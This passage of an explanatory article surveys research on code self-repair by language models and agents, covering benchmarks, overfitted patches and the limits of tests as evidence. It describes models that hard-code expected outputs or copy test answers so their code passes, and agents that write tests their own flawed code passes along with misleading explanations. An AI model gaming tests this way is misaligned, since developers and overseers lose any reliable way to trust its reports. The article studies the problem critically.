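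| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 57.5% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 93.9% | 52.4% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 40.0% | 70.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 96.3% | 72.7% | 63.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 90.2% | 63.6% | 66.5% | 92.2% |

Every model improved, mostly in the first two repairs. Some of these repairs may have corrected the format of the answer rather than the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first score was low partly because the evaluation software sometimes failed to separate the model's code from its reasoning.

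Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.1% of HumanEval problems at its first attempt, more than the 61.7% that LeDex's CodeLlama-13B solved after repair. But Llama's first repair attempt fixed 10 of its 54 failures, or 19%, while CodeLlama-13B fixed about 30% of its wrong programs with one repair. The comparison isn't quite fair because Llama's failures were probably on harder problems, but LeDex's training seems to have taught a skill that this newer small model lacked.

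The type of error also mattered. Across the seven models, repair fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors on HumanEval but only 45% of programs that ran and gave the wrong answer. The error message includes the undefined name, but the model has to find the cause of a wrong answer itself.

Explanations may help these models more than they helped LeDex's models. With two repairs allowed on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points without being asked for an explanation, 11.0 when asked to explain the bug first, and 12.2 when asked to reason step by step. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 9.8, 10.4 and 11.6. However, the 70B model's first-attempt scores varied by 3 points between runs with the same prompt, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

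### Correction without running the tests

*ReflexiCoder* (March 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write a program, review it and revise it in a single response. The method uses tests only during training, to determine the reward, which includes a bonus if the revision is better than the first program.

The trained model is much better, but mostly because its first programs are better. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 37.75%, while the trained model scored 54.12% with the review step and 52.21% without it. On HumanEval, the corresponding scores were 89.02%, 95.73% and 94.51%. Across seven benchmarks, the review step added 0.2 to 1.9 points. Practice at reviewing may still have helped the model write better first programs, since it scored about 5 points higher on average than a version trained only on whether its programs passed.

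A model can also try to predict what the tests would report. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict its own program's output by working through the code step by step. The model then compared its prediction with the expected output and revised the program if they differed. On CodeContests, revision raised its pass rate from 57.8% to 63.2%, compared with 65.3% for a version that used real test results. Without the training, the same procedure made models worse. Qwen3-32B fell by 10.6 points, and the researchers saw models mispredict outputs and ignore the feedback.

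### How current coding agents use the loop

Current coding agents run a version of this loop on whole projects. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In one Anthropic example, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, and the agent runs them, finds three failures and opens the relevant files. Unlike CYCLE, Claude Code chooses which checks to run and, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, stops when it judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information.

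These agents are far stronger than the models Ray's group trained. LeDex's best HumanEval score was 61.7% after a repair, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scores 95.1% in one attempt in ReflexiCoder's comparison. Agents also work on much harder tasks. In SWE-bench, they must resolve real issues in open-source Python projects, which can mean changing several files. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, reports that an early agent resolved about 12.5% of these issues. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset, the best systems passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025.

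Researchers still use reinforcement learning to improve this kind of repair. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to write tests and another to repair code. Without the separate tests, the untrained repair model resolved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues, and training raised this to 68.3%. Adding feedback from the trained test writer raised it to 72.6%, though tests from the untrained writer made the original repair model worse. As in LeDex, more of the gain came from better attempts before the feedback than from the feedback itself.

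Current models are very good at repairing a defect once it has been described to them. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 212 real software changes, each of which had introduced a defect that developers later found and fixed. When given a description of the defect, the models fixed it 91.2% of the time on average. When asked only for the original change, they completed it in 60.7% of cases, but completed it without introducing the defect in only 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did so in 24.5%. Prompting it to look for problems raised its score by 11.3 points, but prompts like this often made models worse at the original task.

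Agents do not reliably find bugs even when that is their task. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested 15 agents on finding and fixing bugs in web applications without a bug report, and the best agent passed 59.0% of the 200 tasks.

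## Can repaired code that passes its tests be trusted?

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose the model in the domino example keeps its faulty rule and adds a line that returns 153 when *n* is 8. The program now passes both supplied tests, for *n* = 2 and *n* = 8, but it still returns 7 for *n* = 4, where the right answer is 11. The added line is an overfitted patch, a change that makes a program pass the available tests without correcting the underlying fault.

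CYCLE's repair loop gives the model expected outputs from the same tests used to score its code. MBPP problems have three tests each and the model gets four revisions, so it could pass by copying one expected output into its code per revision, without solving the problem.

A pass rate can't show whether the model copied. Copying can't easily explain the smallest model's gain on MBPP-Sanitized, because the model kept most of that gain without seeing test results. It could more easily explain the gain on HumanEval, which mostly disappeared without those results. RLEF avoids this problem by using private tests.

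### How the score depends on the tests

HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests, and MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with about 35 times as many. The table gives first-attempt pass rates from *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 87.8% | 91.5% | 76.5% |
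| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 89.0% | 92.6% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0% | 81.7% | 84.7% | 70.6% |

GPT-4o passed the ordinary tests on 346 of the 378 MBPP problems in this comparison, but its programs failed the stricter tests on 57 of those 346, about one in six. The measured benefit of repair also depends on the test suite. Two rounds of repair with detailed feedback from supplied tests raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points on MBPP and 6.6 points on MBPP+.

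LeDex's best HumanEval score after repair is 61.7%, measured on the original tests. HumanEval+ adds more tests to those, so at most 61.7% of the same programs would pass it.

### When the model writes the tests

*Revisit Self-Debugging* also compared two ways for a model to debug code using tests it wrote itself, which may contain the same mistakes as the code. In the usual method, the model compares the program's output with the test's expected output. The other, in-execution debugging, gives the model the values of the program's variables as the program runs, but not whether the test passed.

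The usual method struggled on basic problems but showed some promise on harder competition problems. In-execution debugging gave promising improvements on both. It might help because a model could detect an impossible intermediate value without being given any expected output. For example, the domino program computes 4 tilings partway through its run for a board with three columns, which dominoes can't cover.

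Self-written tests are also a problem in larger projects. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used 449 real software issues to study whether patches overfit to tests that the same model generated. They let the models refine their patches using those tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give these counts in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies.

| Model | Patches passing generated tests | Of these, failed hidden tests | Passing after refinement | Of these, failed hidden tests |
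|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

For each model, refinement produced 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o. Refinement corrected some code, but most of the extra passes were misleading. Even when the models had the benchmark's own test for the reported bug, some patches passed it but failed hidden tests of other behaviour.

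A test can reproduce a bug and still be poor at judging repairs. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests against large pools of correct and incorrect patches. With the best configuration, the generated tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it on 59.29% of tasks. They also accepted every correct patch in the pool and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.21% of tasks. This second standard is very strict, since each task has more than 130 patches on average, but it is closer to what a developer needs from a test.

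Ray also co-authored *Code-Aware Prompting* (Ryan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a study of using language models to generate regression tests, which check that existing behaviour hasn't changed. The test generation is guided by coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests run. High coverage helps because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a test can run a faulty line without checking its result.

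### Ray's work on incomplete patches

If the model misreads the problem, the tests and the code can both be wrong. SemAgent, a repair system from Ray's group, tries to correct such misreadings. *SemAgent* (Pabba, Mathai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. One of Astropy's file readers accepted commands only in capitals, and a user reported that it crashed on "read serr 1 2".

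An overfitted patch makes the reader ignore case for that type of command only. A better patch makes it ignore case when recognising every type of line, but misses a later check that accepts the value "NO" only in capitals. The developers' patch and SemAgent's correct both places.

SemAgent finds the likely location of the bug from crash reports, records of which code ran, and a statistical comparison of passing and failing tests. It then writes an initial patch. A language model restates the user's report as a more general problem, for example by treating a bug with "read serr" as one that could affect all commands. It also breaks down what the file does into steps and proposes further fixes for each. A reviewer agent removes irrelevant fixes, and SemAgent merges the rest with the initial patch and runs the result to refine it.

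Pabba and colleagues tested SemAgent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue version of SWE-bench. SpecRover, the earlier system they built on, has a published score of 111 resolved issues. Adding the repair stage raised this to 126, and adding the reviewer raised it to 134, or 44.66%. If SpecRover's developers used a different language model, some of the first increase may come from the model.

Restating the problem seems to help. On a subset of 50 issues, SemAgent resolved 30 with the restatement and 25 without it. However, all these results come from single runs, and 49 of the 50 issues were cheap to run. SemAgent could also change only one file per issue, and it cost an average of $6.90 each time. The paper gives a higher figure of 51.33% for a possible multi-agent version, but this counts every issue that at least one variant solved, and no single system achieved it.

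REFINE, from October 2025, applies a similar idea to patches from other repair tools. According to Columbia Technology Ventures, it uses the issue description, a draft patch and the surrounding code to generate improved edits, then evaluates them and combines them with the draft. It then checks the result against the project's test suite. Across five repair tools, REFINE improved resolution rates on SWE-bench by about 14% on average and resolved several issues that none of the original tools had.

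Both systems still rely on tests to measure success. SWE-bench counts an issue as resolved when the patch passes that issue's tests. This is a fairer measure than CYCLE's, because Pabba and colleagues gave SemAgent no information about the scoring tests. But a patch can pass those tests and still be wrong in a way they don't cover.

Before Pabba and colleagues added the reviewer, looking for further places to fix also led SemAgent to make some changes that went beyond the issue or risked breaking working code. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' own. They found that AI patches are generally larger than necessary, with the median system changing 121.78% more code than the developers did.

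Luo and colleagues link this partly to repeated refinement and to giving the model a lot of surrounding code. Asking for smaller patches, or shrinking them with other existing methods, lost 49 to 217 resolved issues across four repair systems. They therefore trained a small model to shorten finished patches, which brought the average amount of changed code to within about 4% of the developers' without reducing the number of resolved issues. Shorter patches are easier to review, but SWE-bench's tests are again the evidence that they still work.

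### How often passing patches are wrong

In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), engineers at Google gave a simple repair agent 20 tries at each bug and judged its patches both by tests and by their own inspection. They counted a patch as valid only if it matched the meaning of the developers' fix. The agent produced a patch that passed the tests for 73% of the bugs reported by automated tools, but a valid patch for only 43%. For bugs reported by people, the figures were 25.6% and 17.9%.

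Wu and colleagues describe a similar check on 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. When researchers ran all the developers' tests instead of only the selected ones, 68 patches failed. In generated tests, 260 patches behaved differently from the developers' version, and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests.

A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do in that situation. The true error rate among the 877 is therefore uncertain.

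Stricter tests can also reject good code. Researchers on the SWE-ABS project added tests to SWE-bench Verified and found that some of the new tests for 53 of its 500 tasks checked for behaviour specific to the developers' own patch. After the researchers corrected or removed those tests, the new suite still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Some of these rejections may be mistaken.

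People don't always agree on whether a patch is correct either. In another study, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one. All five agreed on 118. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping uncertain cases separate instead of labeling every patch "correct" or "incorrect".

### Security, speed and readability

In her keynote, Ray described weaknesses in security, efficiency and maintainability. She proposed addressing them by adding good engineering practice to AI models and improving how people work with the models.

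Later evidence supports her concern. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and tested some of the techniques on current models. More capable models wrote more secure and maintainable code, but it was no more efficient. On SusVibes, a security benchmark based on real projects, leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks.

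Asking a model for better code doesn't reliably improve the code. When models had only one attempt, instructions about quality increased the number of maintainability problems that an automated analyser found. This is evidence against putting instructions about good practice in a prompt, though it doesn't rule out other ways of following Ray's proposal.

Kadam also compared 66 techniques with best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes several programs and a ranking method picks one. Each technique had the same computing budget. Although 51 improved on a single attempt, only one clearly beat best-of-*n*, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse than best-of-*n*. As with CYCLE, much of the apparent benefit may come from having more attempts.

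Using an analyser for feedback creates the same risk as showing a model its tests. In Kadam's experiments, revising code in response to an analyser reduced the number of problems the analyser found, but a separate judge rated the revised code lower for every model.

### Other grounds for trust

Ray's two opinion papers consider what else could justify relying on generated code. In *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write that developers accept a colleague's code partly because of the colleague's reputation and because they can ask questions about it. They want stronger checks on an AI agent's code because the agent has no such reputation yet. In the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in April 2026, Roychoudhury and colleagues expect programming to focus increasingly on trust as well as scale.

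They see tests as a first level of trust. An agent could generate tests from the written requirements and check its code against them. It could also infer a specification for each function, stating what must be true before and after it runs. Formal proofs offer more trust than tests alone. The model writes a program and its proof in a language such as Dafny, and separate software checks the proof. The preprint also recommends guardrails that filter malicious inputs and look for vulnerabilities, but these address security and have no clear place in the ranking.

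A proof covers every input in its specification, which no ordinary test suite can do, but it shows only that the program meets that specification. If the specification for the domino program covered only *n* = 2 and *n* = 8, the hard-coded repair would have a valid proof. A full specification would expose the error, but somebody has to write it correctly.

Inferring the specification from existing code has a related weakness, because that code may contain the bug. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment that added generated tests to a repair tool. The tests reduced damage to existing behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but they improved incomplete fixes in only two cases and made them worse in two. Wu and colleagues explain that expected outputs copied from a faulty program can preserve its fault.

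In another study in the audit, larger test suites reduced overfitting but could also lead to fewer correct fixes, because running them left less time to look for other patches.

In the second opinion paper, Aleti and colleagues say that agents produce more code than people can read. They want developers to inspect evidence for the code instead, such as how it meets the requirements, why the agent made its main decisions and what the agent is unsure about. This conflicts with the advice of Pabba and colleagues in *SemAgent* that people should review its output thoroughly before using it. Thorough review will be hard to sustain if AI patches are often twice as large as they need to be.

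But much of this evidence would come from the agent itself. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement can still write tests that its code passes and a convincing explanation of how the code meets the requirement. GPT-4's explanations of its own errors were often wrong and never expressed doubt, and the patches in Ahmed and colleagues' study passed the models' own tests but failed hidden ones. Aleti and colleagues recognise part of the problem and call for checks on an agent's process and on whether it represents its uncertainty accurately, but they offer no tested method for either.

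Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, add that one agent's output often becomes another agent's input. If a planning agent makes a wrong assumption, the agents that write and test the code may all accept it, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the code is right. They also argue that the evidence a patch needs depends on how people use it, so a patch that a developer will read needs less than the same patch committed automatically. Their framework is conceptual, and they haven't tested it.

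As a more practical safeguard, Wu and colleagues recommend recording who or what wrote each test, where its expected outputs came from, and whether the agent saw the test or its results while working. Passing every test is weak evidence if the agent wrote the tests and revised its code until they passed, but much stronger evidence if someone else wrote them and kept them hidden until the agent had finished.

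Aleti and colleagues also want review to continue after release, with AI agents monitoring the software in use. The agents could catch crashes, security problems and unusual resource use that earlier tests missed. Wrong answers are harder to catch. The domino program returns 7 for *n* = 4 without raising an error, and an agent would detect the mistake only if it had an independent way to determine that the answer should be 11.
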